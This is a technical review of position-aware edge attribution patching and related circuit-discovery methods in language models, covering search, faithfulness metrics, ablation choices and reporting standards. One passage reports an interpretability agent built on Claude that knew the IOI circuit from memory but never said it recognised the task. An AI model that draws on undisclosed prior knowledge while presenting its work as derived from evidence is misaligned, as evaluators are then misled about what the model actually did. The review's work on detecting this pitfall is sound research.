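Invalid applications are probably spread unevenly over the dataset, because a schema that doesn't suit one template is likely to fail on most of that template's prompts. If the generator uses the IOI templates equally often, each supplies about 6.7% of the prompts, so a run could lose every prompt from one template and still meet the 90% threshold.

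If 7% of the prompts are discarded, the effect on an edge's average score is limited. An edge that averages 4 on the remaining prompts and −4 on the discarded ones scores 4 instead of 3.44. The greater risk is that the discarded prompts share a template, and the search misses an edge that only that template uses. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that circuits differ between templates in Pythia-160M on IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement. It also reports an extreme case from GPT-2, with circuits found on single prompts. One prompt's own circuit gave a probability difference of 0.07 on that prompt, while a circuit from another prompt gave −0.22, pushing the answer in the wrong direction. Averaging over hundreds of prompts makes such reversals less likely, but the case is a good reason to count discarded prompts by template.

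To compare all circuits on the same prompts, Haklay and colleagues used only those with a valid schema application in every run, about 90% of the dataset. This makes the comparison fair, but the results apply only to prompts that every schema could divide. A researcher could label a few of the discarded prompts by hand and test the finished circuit on them.

Keeping the best of three runs is less of a concern because the choice depends on validity, not on how well the circuit performs, and because Haklay and colleagues published the faithfulness results of all three. However, choosing by validity may favour wide, vague spans over the narrow ones that a position-specific search needs, since a schema with a single span for the whole prompt would always be valid. A better rule would be to accept any run above 90% validity and choose among the accepted schemas by the faithfulness of their circuits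 on a separate set of prompts.

### Newer models and later tools

Haklay and colleagues also tried Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, but neither produced enough valid applications. All three are 2024 models, and current models would probably make far fewer formatting errors. They could also write a short program that applies the schema, which would treat all prompts alike and make mistakes easier to find. It is unclear whether they would choose better spans, and nobody seems to have published a comparison.

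Later work has automated the steps around this one. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present a library that includes PEAP, though they have validated that method only on IOI in GPT-2. The library can identify which columns of a dataset hold the questions and answers, and it checks the data before a search, but it doesn't divide prompts into spans. By default, it drops prompt pairs whose token counts differ. On a set of jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to ignore its safety training, this removed 69 of 334 pairs, twice the loss the 90% bar would allow.

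Other researchers have used language models to explain circuits after the search. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) provides a benchmark of 84 circuits for testing this. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and found a problem that also affects tests of schema writing. The model could list the IOI circuit from memory when asked directly, including the layer and number of individual heads. But during the analysis it never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the original terms.

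A model that knows the IOI circuit could write a good schema for it without learning anything from the prompts or the mask. Using titles such as "First Person" instead of "S1" doesn't rule this out. To test whether their agent relied on its evidence, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones, and its accuracy fell substantially only when more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled. One could test the saliency mask in a similar way by moving its marks to random tokens. If Claude still writes equally good schemas, the mask isn't helping, and a task with no published circuit would be a better test of the pipeline.

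## Building the circuit and testing it at the right positions

Once every edge of the abstract graph has a score, the next step is to choose which edges to keep. Keeping only the highest-scoring ones often produces a disconnected circuit.

### Why the top edges may not form a circuit

Edge scores can differ widely along one path through the model. An MLP block might take in twenty weak signals through edges that each score 1, then pass the result on through one edge that scores 20. A cut-off of 10 would keep the outgoing edge and drop the incoming ones, so the block would have no task information to pass on. Haklay and colleagues warn that circuits built with a cut-off often lack a proper connection between the embeddings and the logits.

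They instead adapt a greedy search from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), the paper that introduced EAP-IG, where greedy circuits were more faithful than sets of top-scoring edges. The search starts with only the logits at the last position. At each step, it looks at the edges leading into components already in the circuit and adds the one with the highest absolute score, along with the component it comes from. Cross-position edges are included, so the search reaches an earlier token whenever it adds one. After $N$ steps, the program removes every component that has no path from an embedding, along with its edges.

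The table traces a search with $N=6$ on eight edges whose scores are invented. H is an attention head, M is an earlier MLP block, N is a later MLP block, and the number after each letter is the position. As in PEAP, an edge that supports the right answer has a negative score.

| Edge | Score | Among the top six | Greedy step |
|---|---|---|---|
| embedding 1 → M1 | −7 | yes | 6 |
| N3 → logits 3 | −6 | yes | 1 |
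| H1 → H3 (value edge) | −5 | yes | 3 |
| H2 → H3 (key edge) | +4 | yes | 4, then removed |
| M1 → H1 (value input) | −3 | yes | 5 |
| embedding 2 → M2 | −2.5 | yes | |
| H3 → N3 | −2 | no | 2 |
| M2 → H2 (key input) | +0.5 | no | |

The top six edges include a route from the first token to H3, but not the edge from H3 to N3. Nothing from the clean prompt reaches the logits, so this circuit does no better than an empty one.

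The greedy search begins at the logits and has to take the weak edge from H3 on its second step, which makes both cross-position edges available. It adds the edge from token 1, then the edge from token 2, and uses its last two steps to trace token 1 back to its embedding. H2 still has no input, so pruning removes it and leaves five edges. If the search had stopped after five steps, pruning would have removed everything.

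A path through the graph may not carry information. If M1 fed H1's key instead of its value, the circuit would look just as connected, but a key has no effect on a value edge. Query edges are worse because they start at the earlier token's copy of the head but carry nothing from it, so the search can waste steps on components whose output never gets through. Haklay and colleagues describe the pruning only in terms of nodes. A program can avoid both problems by splitting each copy of a head into separate query, key, value and output nodes.

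### Better searches and the sign of the scores

Haklay and colleagues compare the procedure to Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, but it evaluates single edges rather than whole paths. If a dozen other edges into the logits had scored 2.1, the search in the example would have used its five remaining steps on them and never added the edge from H3 to N3, which leads to the strongest route.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, replaced the greedy search with integer linear programming. Their program selects the set of at most $k$ edges with the highest total score, such that every component between the input and the output has at least one edge in and one edge out. In early experiments, it raised the total score well above the greedy search's but hardly improved faithfulness, so the scores themselves seem to be the main limitation. The program also scales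 poorly with the number of edges, and a 12-token prompt multiplies the edges of GPT-2 small by 13.

The sign of the scores matters more. Ranking by absolute score includes edges that work against the right answer, and a circuit needs some of these to reproduce the model. For example, the Negative Name Mover Heads are part of how GPT-2 small handles IOI. When Nikankin and colleagues ranked edges only by how much they support the right answer, the greedy circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small outperformed the model. The area under their faithfulness curve was 2.49, while circuits that matched the model at every size would score about 1.

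Absolute ranking can also admit too many opposing edges. Nikankin and colleagues tried reserving a fixed share of the places for supporting edges. On validation data for IOI in GPT-2 small, this nearly halved the average distance from perfect faithfulness, from 0.041 to 0.022. But it gave worse results for three of the other five combinations of model and task, so the share needs tuning for each combination.

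### From spans back to tokens

With a schema, the greedy search produces a circuit over spans, but the model runs on tokens. Equation 9 of Haklay and colleagues converts the abstract circuit $\mathcal C_{\mathcal S}$ into a circuit for prompt $x$ by collecting all the real edges behind each abstract edge:

$$\mathcal C_x=\bigcup_{e'\in\mathcal C_{\mathcal S}} f_{\mathcal S}^{x}(e')$$

The printed equation has a "for all" sign where the accompanying text makes clear that a union is meant. Read literally, the equation would keep only the real edges that correspond to every abstract edge at once, and there are none.

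The size of $\mathcal C_x$ depends on how long the spans are in each prompt. A circuit of four abstract edges gives these numbers of real edges for the shortest and longest IOI prompts from the schema example:

| Abstract edge | 14-token prompt | 20-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MLP block to head, at S2 | 1 | 1 |
| value edge from S2 to "to" | 1 | 1 |
| head to MLP block, within action1 | 4 | 7 |
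| value edge from action1 to action2 | 12 | 35 |
| Total | 18 | 44 |

Haklay and colleagues therefore report the average number of real edges over all prompts. But the greedy search counts every abstract edge as one step, so the last edge in the table counts the same as the first, although it accounts for most of the circuit's real edges. One could divide each abstract edge's score by the average number of real edges it represents before ranking, but this would make it hard for edges between long spans to enter the circuit.

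Empty spans can break a path. If the route from S1 to the answer passes through a span for time words, it exists for a prompt with "afterwards" but not for one without it. The abstract circuit is still connected, so finding the gap would require checking the converted circuits.

### Two kinds of faithfulness

To test a circuit, researchers ablate every edge outside it and compare the output with the full model's. Haklay and colleagues use two measures. Soft faithfulness is the circuit's score on the task metric divided by the full model's, and hard faithfulness is 1 if both have the same top token at the last position $T$ and 0 otherwise:

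$$F_S(\mathcal C)=\frac{M(\mathcal C)}{M(\mathcal M)},\qquad F_H(\mathcal C)=\mathbb 1\{\mathcal C_T=\mathcal M_T\}$$

The two can disagree completely. Take an IOI prompt about Mary and John whose counterfactual begins with Dan, and suppose the model and two circuits give these logits:

| | Mary | John | Dan | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 15.0 | 11.5 | 5.0 | | |
| Circuit A | 11.0 | 7.5 | 12.0 | 100% | 0 |
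| Circuit B | 13.0 | 12.3 | 9.0 | 20% | 1 |

Circuit A preserves Mary's lead over John exactly, but the ablated edges carry information from the counterfactual prompt and make Dan the top answer. The logit difference does not include Dan, so this error does not affect soft faithfulness. Circuit B gives the right answer but loses most of Mary's lead.

Haklay and colleagues prefer hard faithfulness because it is closer to the model's behaviour. That is a good reason for using it on IOI, but it is a strict measure for Greater-Than, where many answers are correct. If the model's top year after 1741 is "45" and the circuit's is "52", hard faithfulness is 0 for that example even though the circuit did the task. It makes sense to report both hard and soft faithfulness.

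Soft faithfulness can also be negative. On the Winobias prompts, the full model prefers the wrong profession, so its logit difference is below zero. If a circuit prefers the right profession, its logit difference is positive, and the ratio of the two is negative. For example, logit differences of −2 for the model and +1 for the circuit give a soft faithfulness of −50%, even though the circuit's answer is better.

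Dividing by the model's score also assumes that a model without the circuit would score zero. In Greater-Than it probably scores less, because the counterfactual year 1701 makes wrong answers likely. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* corrects for this by subtracting the score on the counterfactual prompt from both numbers, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) similarly subtracts the score of an empty circuit:

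$$F=\frac{M(\mathcal C)-M(\varnothing)}{M(\mathcal M)-M(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the full model scores 0.8, the empty circuit −0.4 and the circuit 0.2. Dividing the circuit's score by the full model's gives 25%, but subtracting the empty circuit's score from both before dividing gives a corrected ratio of 50%.

The correction fails when the empty circuit scores almost as well as the full model, because the denominator is then close to zero. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports this problem for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a task about coloured boxes. Resampling from the same 200 test prompts could shift an unchanged circuit's faithfulness by about 122 percentage points.

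### What the ablated edges carry

During the test, a component receives the circuit's own values through the edges that the circuit keeps and replacement values through the others. With $i=1$ for a kept edge and $i=0$ for an ablated one, the input to receiver $v$ at token $t$ is

$$\sum_u\big(i_{u,v,t}\,z_{u,t}+(1-i_{u,v,t})\,z_{u,t}^{*}\big)$$

Here $z_{u,t}$ is the sender's output during the test, which can differ from its output in the full model because the sender's own inputs may be partly ablated.

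Haklay and colleagues extended this method to attention edges without giving the formula. The natural extension is that, for a head at token $t$, the program selects between the two versions of the query, key and value separately for each earlier token. It cannot just overwrite a value at its source, because the circuit may keep the value edge from token 8 to token 12 and drop the one from token 8 to token 11. With counterfactual replacements, two checks catch most mistakes. The program must reproduce the model's output on the clean prompt when it keeps every edge, and on the counterfactual prompt when it keeps none.

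For IOI and Greater-Than, the replacement values come from each prompt's own counterfactual. For Winobias, Haklay and colleagues used mean values, because any counterfactual would have isolated only part of the mechanism. Changing "he" to "she", for instance, isolates the components that handle gender, but the researchers wanted the whole circuit that works out whom a pronoun refers to.

Counterfactual values push the model towards a particular wrong answer, whereas mean values mostly remove information. Miller and colleagues give an example from Pythia-2.8B, which had to pick an athlete's sport from three options. When they ablated the whole model with mean values, accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. With counterfactual values it was 0%, because the counterfactual athlete always played a different sport.

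The two choices can also lead to different circuits. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), mean ablation gives much more complete circuits, because counterfactual ablation misses anything that varies across the dataset but not within a prompt pair. In Greater-Than, both prompts in a pair have the same century, so an edge that carries the "17" of 1741 still carries it after counterfactual ablation, and the search can leave that edge out without making the circuit perform worse. A mean over prompts from many centuries would obscure the number, so the circuit would need the edge. However, the model may never produce the mean on a real prompt, so mean ablation can have unpredictable effects.

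Information about position can be lost in the same way. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes at each token what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the token's position. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under counterfactual ablation, which preserves it. Replacing the edge's value with a separate mean for each position would also preserve the information, while using a single mean over all positions would erase it.

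### Taking means when prompts differ in length

Each mean must be taken over tokens that play the same role in their sentences. The original IOI test ensured this by averaging within each template. Haklay and colleagues say they computed their Winobias means from 16 examples, which cover both pronouns and both stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, but they do not say how they aligned the examples.

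The 16 examples could plausibly belong to one template or serve the whole dataset. In the first case, alignment is easy because every profession and pronoun is a single token and all the prompts have the same length. In the second, the examples cannot cover all 33 pairs of templates, and averaging at a fixed token position would mix tokens with different roles. Anyone reusing this setup should check the released code before trusting the means.

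For datasets without templates, a researcher can average over all tokens in a span and use that average at each of them. This fits the abstract graph, but it gives every word in a long phrase the same replacement and erases their order. Averaging separately for each position within the span, such as all first tokens and all second tokens, preserves more information but leaves few examples for later positions.

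Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's faithfulness rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. This is probably because a mean over a few prompts still favours the particular names in them. Sixteen examples, or the roughly seven per template in the original IOI test, are few enough to raise this concern.

### What happened to the 87%

Miller and colleagues wanted to know how much a faithfulness score says about the circuit and how much about the test. They retested circuits that earlier researchers had published, and described each test by six choices. The original IOI test and a test of a PEAP circuit differ in four of them:

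| Choice | Original IOI test | Test of a PEAP circuit |
|---|---|---|
| How finely to divide the model | heads | heads with separate queries, keys and values, and MLP blocks |
| What to ablate | nodes | edges |
| Replacement value | mean | counterfactual, or mean for Winobias |
| Token positions | the circuit's tokens | the circuit's spans, through equation 9 |
| Direction | remove information from a clean run | the same |
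| Which part to ablate | everything outside the circuit | the same |

No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed had made the same six choices.

When Wang and colleagues ablated heads outside the IOI circuit, and heads inside it at tokens where they had no role, 87% of the full model's logit difference remained. Their circuit also specifies which heads pass information to which, but ablating nodes doesn't test those connections, because information can still pass between any two heads in the circuit, even if the circuit has no edge between them.

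When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the scores were much higher. The median was well over 100% when they tested edges at the specified tokens, which best matches the claim, so the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than GPT-2 small does. This suggests that the published edges leave out connections that weaken the model's preference for the right name. Ablating with counterfactual values gave lower scores than ablating with means, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.

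Ablating at every token position, regardless of the positions in the circuit, consistently lowered the scores. For the docstring circuit, however, the scores fell when Miller and colleagues took into account the token positions that Heimersheim and Janiak had specified but ignored in their final test. The model apparently does significant computation for this task at tokens outside the published circuit.

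Scores varied widely from prompt to prompt even when the test stayed the same. For the IOI circuit, the middle half of the scores could span as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores were higher for prompts with the subject first than for those with the indirect object first. A circuit can therefore have a good average score even if it is far too strong on some prompts and too weak on others.

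The outliers also make the order of averaging important. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 98%, while averaging the ratios for each prompt gives 538%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher numbers by dividing first. Medians are safer when some denominators are small.

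The 87% is still a fair score for a set of heads at certain tokens, but people have often taken it to measure more than that.

Miller and colleagues conclude that researchers should ablate edges when they test a circuit made of edges, and that if a circuit specifies token positions, they should test it at those positions. Otherwise they test a different circuit from the one they describe. Suppose a circuit includes the Duplicate Token Heads only at S2. If the test lets these heads run normally at every token, the score would be the same even if the circuit specified the wrong token. The test should let them run normally only at S2 and ablate them at every other token.

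The search should also use the same replacement values as the test. Miller and colleagues showed on two compiled transformers that three automated methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly once the researchers defined "correct" using the same kind of ablation as the methods. The methods had seemed to fail when the definition used a different kind.

### What a report has to state

A test can be impossible to repeat if its description leaves out small details. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studies how models keep track of objects in boxes. Its test replaces heads outside the circuit with their means "at all tokens except essential tokens". Taken literally, this means that all heads still run normally at the essential tokens, including those outside the circuit. A stricter test would also ablate the outside heads at those tokens, and might well give a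 lower score.

For others to check a position-specific circuit, its report needs to include:

- the model, its tokenizer and the types of edge in the graph, including whether a head has an edge to itself at the same token;
- the schema, the span boundaries for every prompt, and the prompts that the researchers discarded;
- the task metric, the rule for ranking edges (signed or absolute), the number of greedy steps and the pruning rule;
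- the full list of edges with their spans, and the circuit's size in both abstract and real edges, with the range across prompts;
- the replacement values in the search and in the test and, for means, the number of prompts and the way the researchers aligned them;
- the faithfulness formula, the score of an empty circuit, the order of averaging, and the spread across prompts and templates.

Some controls are worth adding. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit ranked above all 100. A small circuit can pass this test easily, since random edges rarely form a path from the prompt to the answer. A stronger control for positions would move the same components to other tokens while keeping a path to the answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues also ablated the circuit itself, which should destroy the behaviour if the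 model has no other way to do the task.

Repeating a test under different conditions shows how much the result depends on them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* sets activations to zero in its main experiments, then repeats them with activations replaced by their means. Feldhus and colleagues checked that their PEAP circuits stayed stable when they resampled the data and paraphrased the instructions in the prompt. Paraphrasing is especially useful for testing a circuit built on a schema, because it changes the lengths of the spans but not their roles.

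## How position-specific circuits compare with pooled ones

Haklay and colleagues compared PEAP with the pooled EAP of Syed and colleagues. They searched for each circuit on 500 prompts and measured its faithfulness on another 500. They ran PEAP with three kinds of schema, written by a person, by Claude, or by Claude with the saliency mask. The tasks were Greater-Than and IOI in GPT-2 small, and IOI and Winobias in Llama-3-8B. They did not use Greater-Than with Llama-3-8B because the model's accuracy on it was 0%. The task's prompts end in a two-digit token, which the model follows with whitespace.

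Position-specific circuits reached high hard faithfulness at much smaller sizes than pooled circuits on every task. Haklay and colleagues plotted these results as curves, without a table of values, and described the size of the advantage only in words.

### Greater-Than and IOI

On Greater-Than, position-specific circuits needed "orders-of-magnitude fewer edges" to be about as faithful as pooled ones. The schema that Claude wrote with the mask did about as well as the human-written one. The schema written without the mask, which left the start year undivided, did worse only at small circuit sizes. The results varied little across three trials, which isn't surprising because every word in this task can have its own span.

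On IOI, the circuits from the automated pipeline were about as faithful as those from the human schema in GPT-2 small, and slightly more faithful in Llama-3-8B. Haklay and colleagues suggest that the human schema, which comes from research on GPT-2 small, may suit the larger model less well.

The explanation is plausible, but the paper's appendix weakens it. Over the three trials in Llama-3-8B, the schemas did not differ significantly, although all of them beat the pooled baseline. The prompts also differed between the two models, because each model's dataset contains only prompts it answers correctly. When the indirect object came first, GPT-2 small answered 92.5% of the prompts correctly and Llama-3-8B answered 71.7%. The safer conclusion is that the choice of schema made little difference on IOI in Llama-3-8B.

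The choice of schema made more difference in GPT-2 small, but not in every trial. The gap between the schemas was smaller in one of the three trials with the indirect object first, and in two of the three with the subject first. The advantage of the human and masked schemas over the unmasked one also shrank considerably when Haklay and colleagues measured soft instead of hard faithfulness.

The schemas were written and applied again in each trial, so the trials show how much the results depend on Claude's schemas. They don't show how much the advantage over pooling would change with a new sample of prompts.

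### Winobias

On Winobias, a faithful circuit has to reproduce the model's stereotyped mistakes. The mask consistently improved the hard faithfulness of circuits from Claude's schemas and made them comparable to those from the human schema. In the trial-by-trial results, the human schema generally did best. Its curve resembled the others shifted to the left, so it seems to have reached the same faithfulness with fewer edges.

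In every trial and with every schema, soft faithfulness fell sharply as the circuits grew, then rose again at larger sizes. Near the low point, the circuits often gave the right answer, although the full model had been wrong on all of these prompts. These correct answers also limit hard faithfulness. If a circuit names the right profession on 40% of the prompts, its hard faithfulness can't exceed 60%. Larger circuits gave the biased answer more often. The effect was stronger when the search treated positions separately.

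Haklay and colleagues suggest that the circuits include components that support both answers at once. A stronger, untested hypothesis is that the small circuits contain the model's real method for resolving pronouns, and that the bias enters with the later edges. One could test this by ablating only the later edges in the full model and checking whether it chooses the right profession more often.

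Mean ablation could also produce the effect. In the dataset used for the main results, the right answer is always the person named first. As Miller and colleagues point out, averaging removes what varies across prompts but keeps what is constant. If all 16 examples used to compute the means also had the right answer first, the ablated edges could still carry a signal that favours the first person. A small circuit would then only need to read that person's profession. Repeating the test with means computed from examples with both answer orders would show whether this matters.

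Circuit sizes are also hard to compare when a curve falls and then rises again, because a small circuit and a much larger one can have the same score. Haklay and colleagues acknowledge that the shape of the Winobias curves makes it difficult to say which method is best.

### What counts as one edge

A pooled search makes one decision about each edge, but Haklay and colleagues seem to count that edge once per token when measuring circuit size. The size axis of their GPT-2 plots has labels up to 131,072 edges, four times the number in the pooled graph. The axis alone doesn't prove this, since the position-specific circuits are plotted on the same axis.

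If they do count every copy, part of the size advantage comes from the unit of counting. Suppose a pooled circuit has 10 edges between eight components, and the prompt has 15 tokens. A position-specific circuit contains the same 10 edges but keeps each of them at only two tokens:

| What one counts | Pooled | Position-specific |
|---|---|---|
| copies of edges, over all tokens | 150 | 20 |
| decisions to keep an edge | 10 | 20 |
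| distinct edges, ignoring tokens | 10 | 10 |
| distinct components | 8 | 8 |
| bits needed to specify the circuit | 128 | 195 |

The position-specific circuit is 7.5 times smaller than the pooled one, the same size, or twice as large, depending on how size is measured. In the last row, size is the length of a description. Miller and colleagues cite a proposal that an ideal circuit should balance faithfulness and completeness against this kind of simplicity. Picking 10 edges out of the 32,491 in the pooled graph of GPT-2 small takes about 128 bits. Picking two of 15 tokens for each edge takes another 67 bits, so including positions makes the description about 50% longer.

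The number of copies is a reasonable measure of how much of the model still runs normally during the test, but a poor measure of how much a search had to specify or how many parts of the model a person would have to study. For example, the 68-edge Greater-Than circuit that Conmy and colleagues found would count as 816 copies on a 12-token prompt.

Many of these copies do nothing, because the two Greater-Than prompts are identical up to token 7. Deleting seven of the 12 copies of every ordinary edge in a pooled circuit, a 58% reduction, would not change its output on any prompt.

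However, useless copies can explain only a limited advantage. If two circuits contain the same ordinary edges, their counts can differ by a factor of at most 12 on a 12-token prompt, because the position-specific circuit keeps each edge at one token or more. "Orders of magnitude" should mean a factor of at least 100, so if pooled circuits consisted only of ordinary edges, the position-specific circuits would also need about one-eighth as many decisions. That substantial reduction could only come from choosing better edges.

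The unit of counting also matters for schemas, but less. The human schema divides the 20-token IOI prompt into nine spans, so an ordinary edge has an average of 2.2 copies instead of 20.

Expressing size as a share of the graph doesn't solve the problem. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), which examines how a number in a prompt can pull a model's answer towards it, uses ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. Shares work well when all methods search the same graph, but pooled and position-specific methods search different ones. In GPT-2 small, 1% of the pooled graph is 325 edges. On a 12-token prompt, these become 3,900 copies, or 0.9% of the expanded graph, so comparing shares is almost the same as comparing copies.

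### Attention in the pooled baseline

The argument about better edges depends on how the pooled baseline handles attention between tokens, which Haklay and colleagues don't describe. The graph that Syed and colleagues used has no cross-position edges, so a head in one of their circuits can attend to any earlier token. If the baseline works the same way, it includes these links without counting them as edges, while PEAP needs an edge for each one. The comparison would then put PEAP at a greater disadvantage than it appears to.

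The baseline might instead add all of a head's cross-position edges whenever it adds the head. On a 12-token prompt, that means 234 edges per head, three for each of the 78 pairs of tokens. A pooled circuit with 30 ordinary edges and 10 heads would then have $30\times12+10\times234=2{,}700$ edges. A position-specific circuit with the same 30 edges at one token each, and one cross-position edge per head, would have 40 edges. It would be almost 70 times smaller, despite containing the same components and requiring more decisions.

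In the first case, a hundredfold advantage would be strong evidence that PEAP finds better edges. In the second, most of the advantage could come from how the baseline counts attention. Anyone citing the size advantage should check the released code to see which case applies.

A fairer comparison would plot the same faithfulness scores against the number of decisions as well as the number of copies, and treat attention the same way in both methods. It would also include a trimmed baseline that ranks edges by their pooled scores, then drops each edge at the tokens where it scores low. If the trimmed circuits did as well as PEAP's, the benefit of separating positions would come mainly from leaving out useless copies. If PEAP still did better, the difference would come from its ranking.

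The pooled method could be stronger too. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* reports that EAP-IG produced more faithful circuits than plain EAP in seven of eight comparisons. Plain EAP scored 0.840 in one comparison on an instruction-tuned Llama model, while EAP-IG stayed above 0.91 on all instruction-tuned models. Plain EAP is a sensible baseline for PEAP because both rely on a single gradient, but beating it doesn't show that PEAP would beat a pooled search with EAP-IG.

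### Whether the right components are in the circuit

A circuit can be smaller at equal faithfulness without being more accurate about which components matter. In the 15-token example, suppose the 10 edges matter only at the two tokens where the position-specific circuit includes them. Then 130 of the pooled circuit's 150 copies are incorrect, a precision of 13%. But both circuits contain the same eight correct components. Pooling almost guarantees low precision about the tokens at which edges matter, but researchers have to measure its precision about components.

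The evidence on components is indirect. Pooled and unpooled scores produce different rankings, as the comparison on IOI showed, and the position-specific circuits do better at small sizes. Haklay and colleagues also take the leftward shift of the human schema's curve on Winobias as a sign that it finds important components earlier. That is a reasonable guess, but they left the analysis of individual components to later work.

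IOI would allow a more direct test, because its hand-made circuit lists 26 heads and the tokens where they act. A researcher could run both searches at several circuit sizes and count how many of the 26 heads each search finds, first at any token and then only at the correct tokens. The researcher would also need to use patching to test any heads that appear only in the new circuits, since the hand-made circuit may be incomplete.

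Methods can agree well on scores and still disagree about components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares EAP-IG with another attribution method, RelP. In the Llama-3.2-3B models, the overlap between the two methods' circuits was only 0.15 to 0.45, depending on the task. PEAP's circuits could easily be just as sensitive to the choice of method, though circuits with different edges may still compute the same thing.

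Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating a search and keeping only the edges that most runs select. For PEAP, this would mean running the search on several samples of prompts and keeping an edge only if it recurs at the same span. The surviving edges would be better candidates for an explanation than those from a single run, and the discarded edges would show how much of the circuit depends on the sample.

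### Whether the circuit is easier to explain

Haklay and colleagues write that position-aware circuits provide "a more concise foundation for mechanistic explanations", but they did not test any explanations. The best argument for the claim comes from the hand-made IOI and docstring circuits. A pooled version of either could contain all the right heads without showing the path from S1 to S2 to End in the IOI circuit or the two roles of head 1.4 in the docstring circuit.

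The main argument against position-specific circuits is their size. The lowest label on the size axis for Llama-3-8B is 2,048 edges, which is too many to study one by one. *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025), which uses pooled IOI circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges in a fine-tuned GPT-2, notes that larger circuits are generally more faithful but harder to interpret. A position-specific circuit with 1,000 edges is probably no easier to read than a pooled one of the same size, and the reader also has to keep track of a token or span for each edge.

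The number of components in a circuit is only a rough guide to how hard the circuit is to explain. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks typically have tens of components, while those made of individual neurons have hundreds to thousands. But a single MLP block may be harder to explain than many of its neurons.

One can also shorten a circuit for readers without discarding the positions. *DifFRACT* (2026), a method for tracing circuits in diffusion models (which generate output by gradually removing noise), merges all copies of a feature into one node and stores a map of where the feature was active. A position-specific circuit could use the same format. The 20 edge copies in the 15-token example would become 10 entries, each followed by its two tokens. The search should still keep positions separate until it has chosen the edges, because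 an activity map can't recover an edge that was dropped when its positive and negative scores cancelled.

An experiment could test whether position-specific circuits explain a model better than pooled ones. One group of readers would get the pooled circuit and another the position-specific one. Both would predict how the model's answer changes when researchers ablate a head, either at every token or at a single one. The position-specific group should do better on single-token ablations, because the pooled circuit doesn't show at which tokens a head matters. If that group also did better on heads ablated at every token, that would be good evidence that positions help people understand the mechanism.

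## What position-specific circuits have shown in larger models

The comparison with pooled circuits used short template sentences in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. Two other studies kept positions separate in models of up to 27 billion parameters. One investigated why language models grade text inconsistently, and the other why they usually handle images worse than text. Neither used a schema, and both dropped some of the positions before drawing conclusions.

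### Aligning texts that a model grades

A language model that grades text may give a different verdict when it answers with a number from 1 to 5 instead of yes or no. Feldhus and colleagues used PEAP to find where in the model this happens. They traced circuits in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 (7B and 14B) and Gemma-3 (12B and 27B). The models rated how grammatical a sentence is (CoLA), how well one sentence follows from another (MNLI), how similar two sentences are (STS-B), how helpful a chatbot's response is (RewardBench) and how positive a customer review is (Yelp).

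Every prompt gives the text, then a question about it, then "Rating:". The metric is the expected rating, $\mathrm{EV}=\sum_r r\,P(r)$. If the model gives "4" a probability of 0.7 and "5" a probability of 0.3, the expected rating is 4.3.

The clean and counterfactual prompts contain different texts with opposite labels and the same number of tokens. For CoLA, one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. These pairs are much less closely matched than IOI pairs. For example, the fifth word may be a verb in one sentence and a noun in the other. The scores therefore reflect every difference between the two sentences. Averaging over many pairs should remove most of the irrelevant differences, since they have no consistent relation to the rating.

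Texts also vary in length from pair to pair, so Feldhus and colleagues count positions from the end of the prompt. This lines up the question and the word "Rating" exactly, but the texts only at their last token. Suppose an edge scores 4 at the verb in every pair, and the verb falls equally often at each of five distances from the end. The edge then averages 0.8 at each of those positions and ranks below an edge that always scores 1 at "Rating". Counting from the end therefore favours edges in the fixed part of the prompt, which could make the judgement seem to happen later than it does.

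### A sign for each pair

The clean prompt has the better text in half of the pairs and the worse one in the other half, so a plain average would cancel the effects of an edge that carries the judgement. To correct for this, Feldhus and colleagues multiply each pair's scores by a sign:

$$g=m\,(z_u-z_u^{*})^{\top}\,\nabla_v \mathrm{EV}(x^{*}),\qquad m=\mathrm{sgn}\big(\mathrm{EV}(x)-\mathrm{EV}(x^{*})\big)$$

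Here $x$ is the clean prompt and $x^{*}$ the counterfactual. The table shows what the sign does to two invented edges:

| Edge | Better text is clean | Worse text is clean | Plain average | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| follows the quality of the text | +0.6 | −0.5 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| raises the rating either way | +0.6 | +0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Without the sign, the search would keep the second edge and miss the first.

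Always using the better text as the clean prompt would also prevent the cancellation. But the gradients are computed on the counterfactual run, so they would then reflect only how the model responds to bad texts. With balanced pairs, half of the gradients come from good texts.

The search used 145 pairs for CoLA, up to 500 for MNLI and at most 200 for each of the other tasks.

### What 200 edges recover

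To test a circuit, Feldhus and colleagues started from the counterfactual run and restored the highest-scoring edges to their clean values, each only at its own tokens. They then measured how much of the difference in expected rating this recovered. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring 200 edges or fewer recovered at least 87% of the difference for the median pair. Restoring random edges recovered almost none of it.

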